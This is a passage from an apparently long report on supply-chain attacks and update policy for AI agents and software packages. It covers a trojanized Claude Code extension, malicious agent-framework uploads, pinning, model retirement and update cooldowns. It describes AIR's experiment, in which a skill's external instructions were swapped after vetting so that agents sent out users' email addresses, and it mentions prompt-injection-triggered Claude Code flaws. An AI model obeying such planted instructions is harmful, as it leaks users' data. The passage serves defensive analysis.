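In the next case, an attacker tampered with Anthropic's Claude Code extension without breaking into Anthropic. Cursor serves extensions from a cache, a store of copies that speeds up downloads. On 29 October 2026 the attacker put altered copies of the extension directly into that cache, while the originals on Open VSX stayed clean. The altered copies were available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. Jenn Gile of the research group OpenSourceMalware warned in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized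 with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) that anyone who had left automatic updates on could have received one.

The attacker reached the cache through Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a collection of recorded agent sessions, and Fireworks exposed the key. A few of the recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into other Cursor systems, where they found the credential for the cache. Agents often handle passwords and keys as they work, so a company that keeps recordings of their sessions may be storing credentials that an attacker could use to hijack its updates.

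The altered extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. On most machines it lacked the administrator rights for one essential step. It still sent out details of the machine and left files behind, so uninstalling it was not always enough.

Cursor took its whole extension marketplace offline, confirmed that no other extensions had changed, replaced its keys and rebuilt the service. During the shutdown, users could not get legitimate updates from it. Cursor's *Security notice*, from the day of the attack, identified only one altered version. Two weeks later the company named a second, so an organisation that had searched its machines only for the first had to search again.

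### Microsoft's agent-framework packages

On 17 November 2026 an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Many companies rebuild their software automatically, and a build can fetch the newest version of any package that isn't pinned to a specific one. The build system then acts as an update channel, even though Python packages don't normally update themselves on a running machine. Build systems also often store credentials for the company's cloud accounts.

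The first malicious version of agent-framework appeared at 20:35 UTC, and PyPI blocked it at 21:06. The attacker uploaded another at 21:08, which PyPI blocked at 21:16, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert*. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that the attacker could still publish after the first release was removed.

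Both versions collected credentials, especially those for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for build systems. Starting any Python program in an affected environment could trigger the theft, even if the program had nothing to do with agents, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026). Applications that used the toolkit kept working normally, so there was no fault to prompt an investigation.

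Nobody knows how many people installed the malicious versions. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would be downloaded roughly 160 times in 39 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found that the attacker's collection point had captured at most 50 transmissions. A single transmission could contain working keys to a company's cloud, so even a few victims could mean serious damage.

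On 25 November Microsoft confirmed that both releases were unauthorised. It said its other packages were unaffected and advised customers to rebuild affected systems and replace any credentials that might have been exposed. It also kept the project's GitHub repository closed, with no date for reopening. The attacker's way in is less clear, but Read found no matching release in the repository and no malicious code in its main branch, which suggests that the attacker uploaded the packages directly to PyPI.

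### AIR's experiment with a skill

Attackers can also change what an agent does without publishing a new version. In an experiment in June 2026, the security firm AIR put a skill for designing web pages into a popular marketplace. The skill had agents follow setup instructions on an outside web page that AIR controlled. While the marketplace's maintainers and several automatic scanners were checking the skill, the page led to genuine documentation. AIR replaced the instructions after many people had installed the skill. The new instructions only made agents send AIR the user's email address, as The Hacker News reported.

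The web page was an update channel, since AIR could use it to change what every installed copy read. Pinning the skill would have kept its files the same, but an organisation's agents would still have followed the new instructions.

AIR claims to have reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR had a reason to make the problem look large because it was launching its own managed marketplace for skills. The weakness itself is better established. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had got past several skill scanners, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that the outside content a skill fetches can change after someone has vetted the skill.

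The scanners AIR tested examined only the files in the package, so running more scanners would not have solved its problem. Scanners also disagree with one another. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined warnings.

### What each defence would have stopped

The defences in the table protect different points between a publisher and a user. The table shows what would probably have happened if each defence had been fully in place and the software on the user's machine, or the store where relevant, had enforced it. The Update Framework is an open specification for update systems that divides the power to approve a release among several keys.

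| Case | Publisher's signature | The Update Framework, with two signers | Public log of releases | Two-person approval | Renewed consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven | Yes | Yes | No, but the company could have noticed sooner | Yes, if the store required it | No |
| Nx Console | Only if the stolen credentials gave no access to signing | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Claude Code on Cursor | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the editor refused unlogged copies | No | No |
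| agent-framework | Probably | Probably | No | Probably, if PyPI required it | No |
| AIR's skill | No | No | No | No | No |

### Signed packages

A publisher signs an update with a private key, which produces a signature for that exact file. The user's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file. A valid signature shows where the update came from but doesn't show whether it is harmless.

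Signatures work best in a case like the altered Claude Code extension. The attacker changed Anthropic's file without having Anthropic's key, so an editor that required Anthropic's signature would have rejected the altered file. Cyberhaven's signing keys were also safe, but the Chrome Web Store did not let the company sign its extension, so browsers could rely only on the store's approval of the upload. Cyberhaven later planned to host the extension itself and have its other software on customers' computers check it.

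The Nx Console attacker used a real publisher's credentials. Hartman warns that a release can be illegitimate even when the publisher account is legitimate, and the marketplace's badge applied only to the account. A release system that automatically signs whatever an authorised developer submits will also sign what an attacker submits with that developer's stolen credentials.

A more detailed kind of signature, called provenance, records which build system made a package and from what code. Requiring provenance at installation would probably have stopped the agent-framework releases, because neither version came from a release in Microsoft's repository. But attackers in an earlier wave of TeamPCP's campaign had hijacked genuine release systems, so their malicious packages carried valid provenance. Forty-two packages in the wave of 19 May displayed forged verification badges on the website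 of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone who relied on the badge instead of having software verify the signature would have wrongly trusted the package.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for update systems that should stay safe even after someone steals a key. It has four main roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role says which keys clients should trust for the other roles, and can replace a stolen key.
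- The targets role signs a list of the files that clients may install, with a hash (a short fingerprint) of each. It can delegate parts of the list to individual projects.
- The snapshot role signs the version numbers of the current lists, so that an attacker cannot combine old lists with new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest, so that clients can tell if somebody is withholding updates from them.

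A role can require a threshold of signatures, such as two out of three. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least two of the three keys is about 0.7%. If all three keys are on the same build server, one break-in may expose them all, and the threshold adds little protection. TUF therefore allows the root and targets keys to stay offline, on devices that their holders connect only to sign. The timestamp key has to be online because it signs new statements often.

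TUF would have stopped the attack on Cursor's cache. TUF clients compare each file's hash with the signed list, so they do not have to trust a cache, and the altered extension's hash would not have matched.

Whether signing would have stopped the malicious Cyberhaven, Nx Console and agent-framework uploads depends on who holds the targets keys. If each publisher keeps its own keys offline and two people must sign, one employee's stolen permission is not enough to release an update. If the registry holds the keys and automatically signs whatever publishers upload, users are protected from a tampered cache, but the registry would have signed every one of these malicious uploads.

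TUF would also have let PyPI deal with the second agent-framework release. If the attacker was using a stolen signing key, PyPI could have revoked the key when it blocked the first version, and clients would have rejected any later release signed with it.

Signature thresholds can delay emergency releases. Cyberhaven had to publish its clean version over Christmas, and under a two-signature rule it would have needed to find two key holders who had their devices with them. A publisher can reduce this problem by giving keys to more people than the threshold requires, but each extra key is another that an attacker could steal.

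### Public logs of releases

A public log is a list of releases that anyone can read and nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Software on the user's machine can refuse a package that is missing from the log, and publishers can watch the log for releases they did not make.

If Cursor's editor had required a log entry, the attacker would have had to log the altered extension for the editor to accept it. Anthropic could then have seen a release in the log that it had never made.

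For the other hijacked packages, a log would mainly have helped people notice the attack. Cyberhaven took more than 22 hours to find the malicious version, and afterwards it set up notices to engineers and security staff for every new release. Even a prompt notice would have arrived in the early hours of Christmas morning, and someone would still have had to read it and act.

Nx found the malicious version of its software within minutes, but a GitHub employee had already received it. A release's log entry appears at about the same time as the release, so it protects users only if their software waits to install the update until somebody has had time to read the entry.

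### Approval by two people

Nx's chief executive, Jeff Cross, admitted that the malicious version of Nx Console was released "without manual approval" from the project's other administrators. Nx now requires two administrators to approve each release. That rule would probably have stopped the attack, because the attacker had one developer's credentials. It would fail if the second administrator approved releases without looking at them.

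The store or registry has to enforce the two-approval rule. Requiring two approvals in Cyberhaven's own release process would not have stopped the attacker, who published directly to the Chrome Web Store. Several of Cyberhaven's senior developers also had standing access to the store. Cyberhaven removed that access, left routine publishing to its automated system and gave its security team control of a separate emergency account. The agent-framework attacker seems to have avoided Microsoft's normal release process in a similar way. At Cursor, the attacker changed the cache, which required no release approval.

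Credentials that can publish on their own are very common. After the May attacks, GitHub cancelled about 61,000 npm access tokens that could change packages without a second login check, according to Hartman. Shorter-lived credentials would also help. In its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation promised to shorten the default lifetime of the registry's tokens, make revocation faster and scan extensions at publication. In the Nx case, the malicious release came about a week after the TanStack attack, so a credential that lasted only a day or two might have expired before the attacker used it.

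A second approver is also one of the few defences against a publisher who turns malicious. The maintainers who attacked event-stream and XZ Utils had the right to publish, so their releases could have carried valid signatures and appeared in any log. An independent reviewer might have stopped them. But the reviewer has to examine everything the update depends on. AIR's skill passed human review because the marketplace's maintainers saw a harmless version of the instructions.

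### Asking the user again

When an update requests significant new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. This protects people when an update to a simple tool requests access to every website. It would not have helped Cyberhaven's customers, because the malicious version could use the extension's existing permissions.

In the other cases, there were even fewer permissions to request, because a VS Code extension already has the editor's own permissions, a Python package can do whatever the program using it can do, and a skill uses the access the agent already has. Kan and colleagues found that in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, permissions a user had granted to a tool could persist after the tool's code changed.

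A framework could instead ask for approval whenever a tool's code changes, but most requests would be for harmless updates. Claude Code can change from one day to the next, and few people would read such frequent requests carefully.

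## What does it cost to keep an agent at an old version?

A company that had pinned Claude Code before 26 March 2026 would have avoided the bug that discarded the model's reasoning, and one that had pinned Nx Console would have avoided the malicious version in May. But a pin also blocks fixes, and many pins end on a date someone else chooses.

### What pinning is good for

Suppose an insurer's agent rejects a claim in March and the customer appeals in October. To find out why the agent rejected it, the insurer has to rerun the claim through the same model, prompt and harness. If the agent has updated itself since March, a different answer may only reflect the updates. Even a pinned agent may not give the same answer every time, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. But the insurer can run the claim through the pinned agent a hundred times and see how often the agent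 rejects it. The result will apply to the agent that made the decision in March, except for any effects of changes in the serving system, which customers cannot pin.

Pinning also keeps earlier tests valid. Some organisations let an agent do a job only after checking that it does the job properly, and that check covers only the version tested. A vendor's benchmark scores are no substitute. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, point out that a model can lead the coding benchmarks and still break a financial firm's formatting rules. They consider one successful test run weak evidence, because the same test can give different scores on different days, and put more trust in good scores on many inputs over several weeks. Organisations can't collect that evidence for an agent that changes every few days.

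Pinning also makes audits easier. In regulated fields, an organisation may have to show how an AI system contributed to a decision. If the agent is pinned, a short list of versions and the dates they changed is enough to identify the version used in each of thousands of decisions. Without a pin, the organisation has to record the version of every component each time the agent acts.

Finally, pinning allows time for the organisation to test a new version before relying on it and for other customers to find its faults, though how long to wait has to be calculated separately.

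These benefits depend on choosing a good version to freeze. A company that froze Claude Code on 5 April 2026 would have kept the reasoning bug, which Anthropic fixed for everyone else five days later.

### Known flaws stay open

GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw that let code escape the sandbox Claude Code uses on Macs. To exploit it reliably, an attacker had to get someone to copy a code repository containing a prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow the attacker's instructions, and run Claude Code on it. Version 2.1.163 contained the fix. Copies that updated automatically received it, but anyone who updated by hand had to install a newer version. An organisation that had stayed on 2.1.154, the oldest version that can run Claude Opus 4.8, would presumably still have had the flaw.

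Being careful does not always protect people on an old version. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reported flaws in Claude Code that an attacker could trigger when a user opened an untrusted project. In one of them, the project's settings sent Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, those requests could expose the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account, before Claude Code displayed a warning about the project. A user who read the warning and declined could therefore still lose the key. Anthropic had fixed these flaws by version 2.0.65.

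A fix can also increase the danger to anyone who does not install it. *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk* (Pik, 2026), a blog post for the security vendor Backslash, argues that Claude Code's changelog gives attackers a roadmap because it describes what was broken and which version fixed it. Pik also complains that Anthropic does not alert customers to such fixes. That is slightly overstated, since Anthropic published a formal advisory for the sandbox flaw, but someone in the organisation still has to look for it and act on it.

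### How fast attackers move

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw differ widely because they count from different starting points and cover different flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analysed 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median flaw was added 80 days after it was published, down from 120 days in 2025. Of the 495 flaws, 23% had evidence of exploitation on or before the day they were published.

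Other measures give much shorter times. The security company Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The median fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch on average. That figure comes from break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Because it is a mean, a few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could lower it considerably.

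All three figures leave out the flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was only 1.4% of the number newly published. Around 200 flaws were attacked within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier half-years, although the number of published flaws had risen by 45% in six months. Most of the flaws in a pinned agent will therefore never harm its owner, but it is difficult to tell which ones will. CISA's current directive sets patching deadlines as short as three days for the riskiest flaws, and one of its criteria for risk is evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

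Few organisations are that fast. Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches found that the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and many of them are running old versions without having decided to.

These statistics come mostly from ordinary software, but attackers now exploit AI products too. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in them. Attackers who broke into LangFlow, a tool for building agents, stole credentials that were probably for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. LangFlow often runs on a server that anyone on the internet can reach. A coding agent on a laptop is harder to attack because its user has to open something the attacker wrote, so attackers may take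 longer to exploit its flaws. But coding agents spend much of the day opening other people's code and web pages.

### The PHP emergency patches of October 2026

The October 2026 emergency in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, is an example from outside AI of what happens, hour by hour, around an urgent update. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker without an account run code on a web server.

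Fear of a bad update had already delayed the repair. In 2024 a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). PHP's security team worked out several fixes, but each had a drawback. Some would have broken existing programs, some could have given attackers a new way to crash servers, and some needed changes to many third-party extensions. Nobody knew of a working attack, the team made decisions by consensus, and the work stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers, and the fix became the foundation's top priority.

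The foundation planned to give large web hosts the patches before it told the public. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Based on the timings in CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), the patches came out at about 14:00 UTC on 21 October, so even someone who installed them immediately had been exposed for about four days.

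The mass attack that many people expected had not happened by late October. On 23 October dozens of experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that no attempt had succeeded and that most public attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. CrowdSec recorded attempts from 1,187 addresses in five days, and the number of new addresses each day stayed flat over the weekend. One researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but these were on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy. As of 26 October there were no public reports of a real victim, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

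However, there were already victims by then. Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) relayed the security company Dream's discovery of 24 compromised firewalls, including some that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Most of those attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patch. The attackers had built their own version of the exploit for one maker's firewalls and picked targets in four countries. An ordinary website that patched a week late probably came to no harm, but an organisation targeted by a capable attacker could not safely wait three days.

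Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the quiet outcome to early patches and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws, and warns that the next case may turn out worse. An earlier flaw in WordPress, the website software, was easier to exploit. WordPress released a security update on 17 July, and by 21 July attackers were stealing credentials and installing malicious files on unpatched sites, according to Field Effect's *WordPress wp2shell attacks escalate following public PoC release* (2026).

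The PHP case also shows how an old pin makes an emergency harder to handle. The flaws went back to PHP 5.4, but the project issued ready-made fixes only for its four newest branches, 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) also lists fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 as source code that an administrator would have to compile, but none for older versions. Somebody still running PHP 7.2 therefore had to move to a much newer version, and find out what that broke, in the same week that attackers were scanning the internet for servers like theirs.

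### When a pinned model retires

A pinned model on a provider's servers is available only until the provider shuts it down, whereas a pinned program can run for as long as its owner keeps a copy. Providers usually announce the shutdown date in advance, and customers have until then to choose and test a replacement. After the shutdown, requests for the old model either fail or go to a different model, depending on how the service is set up.

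OpenAI gave developers 182 days' notice for the three image models it retired on 1 December 2026. Customers who use a model through another company's platform can get far less. On 18 February 2026, UiPath told users of its automation software in its *Agents release notes* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.5 would be unavailable from 27 February, and that agents using it would move automatically to Sonnet 4.5. That left six full working days between the two dates, so a company with 20 such agents would have had to test more than three a day. Anthropic had already announced the model's deprecation, so part of its notice period may have passed before UiPath's customers heard about it.

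UiPath described the automatic move as a way to avoid disruption. The move kept the agents running, but on a model their owners might never have tested for the job. That is probably better than an outage for an agent that drafts marketing text. The owner of an agent that approves payments might prefer an outage, which is obvious, to a subtle change in behavior that may go unnoticed for weeks.

Atlassian, which makes project management software, handled a similar change more gently. It had planned to move every remaining customer agent in its Rovo product to a new model by 31 March, but postponed the move by 14 days after customers asked for more time, especially for complex automations (*Extended Testing Window for New Rovo Agents Backend Model Until April 14*). The post does not give the date of the original announcement, so the total notice is unclear, but the extension alone was longer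 than UiPath's whole notice period.

Until 14 April, when the choice ended for everyone, Atlassian's customers could also switch one agent to the new model, run their tests and switch back, or test a duplicate while the original kept working. About 30% of existing agents' traffic was already on the new model, and Atlassian reported far fewer errors there. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since customers with the most delicate agents had good reason to switch last.

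Both companies eventually forced the change. A customer who waited and moved from Sonnet 3.5 straight to 4.5 took on the differences of several model releases at once. If the agent then got worse, the customer could neither try the intermediate versions one by one to find the cause nor go back to 3.5. Updating more often spreads out the work but requires more rounds of testing, so a company with cheap, reliable tests loses little by moving early, while one that tests by hand has good reason to skip versions. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the deadline but has to maintain the serving system and any safety filters itself.

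### Can vendors deliver urgent fixes separately?

Many of the drawbacks of pinning would disappear if customers could install security fixes without other changes. One way traditional software allows this is backporting, in which developers apply a fix to older versions as well as the newest. WordPress did this in July, when it patched three release lines and switched on forced automatic updates for the affected versions, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). A site on version 6.8 could get the fix in 6.8.6 without moving to 7.0.

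Sometimes the software does not have to change. When PHP's developers learned of another, less serious flaw on 23 October, they recommended turning off one feature until the next routine release (The Hacker News, 2026). A firewall in front of the software can also block requests that look like a known attack. CrowdSec had such a rule running three hours and 47 minutes before PHP released its fix. These measures give an organisation time to test the real patch, but a blocking rule stops only the forms of attack its writers thought of.

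Claude Code's security fixes are harder to separate from other changes. Pik found them in the changelog among items such as faster streaming and a dark mode switch, and people who update by hand are advised to install the latest version. A customer who wants one fix therefore also gets the new features and defaults added since their last update.

EU law will soon push vendors towards separation. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its rules on updates require manufacturers to:

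- install security updates automatically by default, where this suits the product, within an appropriate time
- give users a clear and easy way to opt out
- tell users about available updates and let them postpone installation temporarily
- provide security updates separately from new features where this is technically feasible

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but these requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours.

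The Act gives customers who want to stay on an old version less help than the list suggests. A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version may fix only the newest one, if existing users can move to it free and without extra spending on their hardware and software environment. The Act does not specify whether the cost of retesting an agent's work counts as such spending. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the rules, state that the duty to update automatically should not cover products for professional networks where users would not expect automatic updates, particularly in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations.

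The Act has no separate update rules for AI models. It covers remote services that the manufacturer provides and that a product needs in order to work, so it probably covers the hosted model behind an installed agent but may not cover an agent that exists only as a website. The Act can require separation for a model only as far as this is "technically feasible".

### Why models are harder to patch

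Providers and vendors can change some parts of an agent without changing the model's weights. If attackers find a phrase that makes an agent reveal passwords, the provider can add a filter that blocks the phrase, or the vendor can add a warning to the system prompt. OpenAI's first repair to the flattering version of GPT-4o also left the weights unchanged. A filter on the provider's servers also protects customers who have pinned the model, since they cannot pin the filter.

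Even these small patches can have side effects, as Anthropic's length limit for Claude Code did. Badagi and colleagues warn that a prompt change that improves 90% of cases may make the other 10% worse. But a vendor can easily remove a harmful line or filter.

Retraining is different because a model has no separate security component. It uses the same weights to write code, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, so training that changes one behaviour can shift the others. If a provider trains a model to be more suspicious of instructions hidden in web pages, for example, the model may also start to ignore legitimate instructions in a customer's own documents. The provider can test for the side effects it expects, but it cannot extract the improvement and apply it to the old weights the way WordPress's developers applied a few corrected lines of code to version 6.8.

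A retrained model also needs a new name if the provider keeps its snapshots fixed, as Anthropic promises to do. Customers who pinned the old snapshot will not get the improvement until they switch, and then they have to retest everything the agent does, including behavior the provider did not mean to change.

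## How long should an organisation wait before installing an update?

A holding period is a fixed delay between an update's publication and its installation. It gives others time to find and withdraw a bad update before the organisation installs it. Programmers usually call this delay a cooldown, and many tools adopted it around the time William Woodruff argued for it in November 2025. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the attacker had less than a week to act in eight of the ten software package attacks Woodruff examined.

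Most tools implement the delay as a filter. The registry records when each version was published, and the program that chooses versions ignores any that are too new. An organisation with a seven-day hold still updates automatically, but it always runs the version that was newest a week ago.

### Support in current tools

The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added holding periods in September 2025. Bun, npm and the three main Python installers followed, and Ruby's Bundler did the same in June 2026. Go's developers are still discussing the idea. Some of these holds are weaker than they look. pnpm 11 has a one-day hold on by default, but *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) explains that pnpm installs a newer version anyway if no version that meets the project's requirements is old enough. pnpm does not make this exception when the user sets the hold explicitly.

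Dependabot, GitHub's package update tool, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The security company Snyk waits 21 days before automatically proposing an upgrade, and customers cannot change the delay.

While Dependabot's hold was still optional, few projects used it. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted it by the end of April 2026. Seven days was by far the most common choice, but many projects may not have worked that number out themselves. Of the 75 that adopted a hold purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic checker, and one such checker, zizmor, flags any hold shorter than seven days by default.

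VS Code's delay for editor extensions applies only to automatic updates, so someone who installs an extension for the first time gets the newest version immediately. Cursor's equivalent also covers first installations. A team's administrator can set the delay in hours for everyone, according to a reply to jsimecek in *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a feature request on Cursor's forum. Claude Code's optional "stable" channel delays updates to the agent itself by about a week.

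Managed Chrome lets administrators pin an extension's version, but this is a poor substitute for delaying updates. According to Google's *Pin Chrome app or extension updates*, administrators can keep an extension at its current version or move it to the latest one, but they can't choose a version from last week. When they do update, the version they get may be only an hour old. Google also warns that people forget to unpin.

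### How long known bad updates lasted

The table applies two holding periods to six bad updates from the hijacks and vendor regressions already described. The results for the last three apply only if the fault came with the installed program, because customers cannot hold back a change on Anthropic's servers.

| Bad update | How long it lasted | With a one-day hold | With a seven-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|
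| Nx Console, May 2026 | 18 minutes | Avoided | Avoided |
| Claude Code extension on Cursor, October 2026 | About 11 hours | Avoided, if the hold counts from the tampering | Avoided, on the same condition |
| Cyberhaven, December 2024 | About 25 hours | Active for 78 minutes after the hold ends | Avoided |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | Arrives a day late | Arrives a week late, unless someone skips it |
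| Claude Code lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Arrives a day late | Arrives a week late |
| Claude Code lower effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Arrives a day late | Arrives a week late |

A one-day hold would probably have kept out the malicious Cyberhaven version, but only narrowly. The 25-hour attack lasted 78 minutes longer than such a hold, but Cyberhaven had removed the version from the store by about 00:54 UTC, at least 38 minutes before the hold would have ended, and browsers cannot install a version that the store no longer offers. The hold would have failed if the company's security team had noticed the attack two hours later.

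Whether a hold would stop an attack like the one in the Cursor case depends on how it measures age. The attacker changed the file behind an existing version number instead of publishing a new version. If Cursor counted from the day Anthropic released the genuine version, the altered copy might already have been old enough to install. Dependabot has a similar weakness with GitHub Actions, the scripts that run a project's builds. It counts from the date of the underlying code, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day hold.

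Larger collections of attacks also favour a short wait. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026. A strict one-day hold would have kept out 36, and a seven-day hold 40. People discovered the March 2026 hijack of axios, a popular JavaScript package, after about three hours. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) estimates that a 12-hour wait would have stopped it. Datadog considers 12 hours an aggressive minimum and says a week is the usual advice. GitHub reviewed 21 incidents and chose three days as a compromise between avoiding most short-lived attacks and holding packages back too long (*The case for a cooldown*).

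None of these collections is a random sample, because they contain only attacks that somebody caught and wrote about. The XZ Utils backdoor took about five weeks to find, which is longer than any hold discussed here. The table is smaller still, with six cases, so an organisation can't use it to estimate what share of future bad updates a given hold would stop.

### Why waiting does little about regressions

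With an ordinary filter, lengthening the hold to seven days would not avoid the four-day length limit. The version Anthropic released on 16 April becomes old enough to install on 23 April, but the repaired version, released on 20 April, is too new to install until 27 April. The customer therefore has the length limit for the same four days, a week later than everybody else.

When a version has been hijacked, the store or registry normally removes it, so it is no longer available to install when the hold ends. Vendors usually respond to a regression by publishing a newer version but leave the faulty one available, so a filter that checks only age will still choose the faulty one.

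Someone therefore has to use the waiting time to identify the fault and skip that version. Anthropic does this for Claude Code's stable channel. But Anthropic took 15 days to fix the bug that discarded the model's reasoning, and it could not have made a channel running a week behind skip that version before finding the fault. Developers of Dart's package manager are discussing automatically skipping any version soon followed by a newer one. This could have kept out the length limit, but it would also skip good versions of an agent with almost daily releases.

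A hold can prolong the damage from a malicious update that gets through. Cyberhaven repaired its customers' browsers by publishing a clean version. A customer who had received the malicious version despite a one-day hold would have had to wait another day for the repair or override the hold.

### A simple model of the choice

The formula below is an illustration devised for this reference, not an established result. It estimates the expected loss from waiting d days to install one update:

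L(d) = pB·S(d) + qV·(1 − e^(−λd))

- p is the chance that the update is bad, and B is what a bad update would cost.
- S(d) is the share of bad updates that are still undetected after d days.
- q is the chance that the update fixes an exploitable flaw, and V is what an attack through that flaw would cost.
- λ is the daily exploitation rate, which determines how fast the chance of an attack rises while the flaw stays open.

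As the organisation waits, the first part of the formula shrinks and the second part grows. *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) used the same curve, 1 − e^(−λt), for the risk of delaying a patch.

Suppose that pB is 1 and qV is 10, so an attack through the open flaw is the larger worry, and that people detect 80% of bad updates within two days, so S(0) is 1 and S(2) is 0.2. If the organisation installs the update at once, the expected loss is 1.0 at any exploitation rate, because the flaw is never left open.

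| Daily exploitation rate | Loss from bad updates after two days | Loss from the open flaw after two days | Total for a two-day hold | Total for installing at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.0 |

At the lower rate, attackers have about a 26% chance of exploiting the flaw within a month, and waiting two days is clearly better. At the higher rate, they have an even chance within a week, and the expected loss from waiting is twice that of installing at once. Installing at once becomes the better choice above a rate of about 0.042 per day. A server that anyone on the internet can reach is more likely to exceed that rate than a coding agent on a laptop.

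If all bad updates were hijacks like the ones Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, S would be about 0.12 after one day and 0.02 after seven. At λ = 0.01, the loss would be about 0.22 for a one-day hold and 0.70 for a seven-day hold. The extra six days stop a few more hijacks but leave security flaws unpatched for much longer. If security fixes skip the hold, the second part of the formula no longer applies to the updates left waiting, and a week's hold does little harm beyond delaying features and ordinary bug fixes. This explains much of the disagreement between people who recommend a day and people who recommend a week.

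The formula leaves out a good deal. Attacks tend to come in bursts after someone publishes a working method, so λ is not constant, and S falls much more slowly for regressions than for hijacks. An organisation will also have to guess most of the numbers, but it can still use the formula to find out which guess the decision depends on.

*Dependency cooldowns considered harmful* uses a more detailed model to argue against long holds. It assumes that a typical Python service faces 25 newly announced flaws a year in the packages it uses, and one malicious release every ten years. On those assumptions, an eight-day hold prevents one compromise every 69 years and adds 175 days of exposure to known flaws each year, counting each flaw separately. The hold is worthwhile only if one compromise does as much harm as about 12,000 of those days. The post gives this as a rough estimate and accepts a one-day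 hold as having no downside, because the service in the example checks for flaws only once a day anyway.

The argument is weaker for an agent that updates itself. The model assumes that the service normally updates once a week, so even without a hold it waits three and a half days on average. An agent that installs new versions within hours lacks this accidental protection. Setting the ordinary wait to zero in the same model lowers the break-even point from 12,000 days to about 2,200. Almost all the harm from waiting in the model comes from delaying security fixes, which Dependabot exempts. Still, the post is right that a hold has a downside, and Schneider (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns*, goes too far in calling a seven-day delay "zero-cost".

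### What happens if everyone waits

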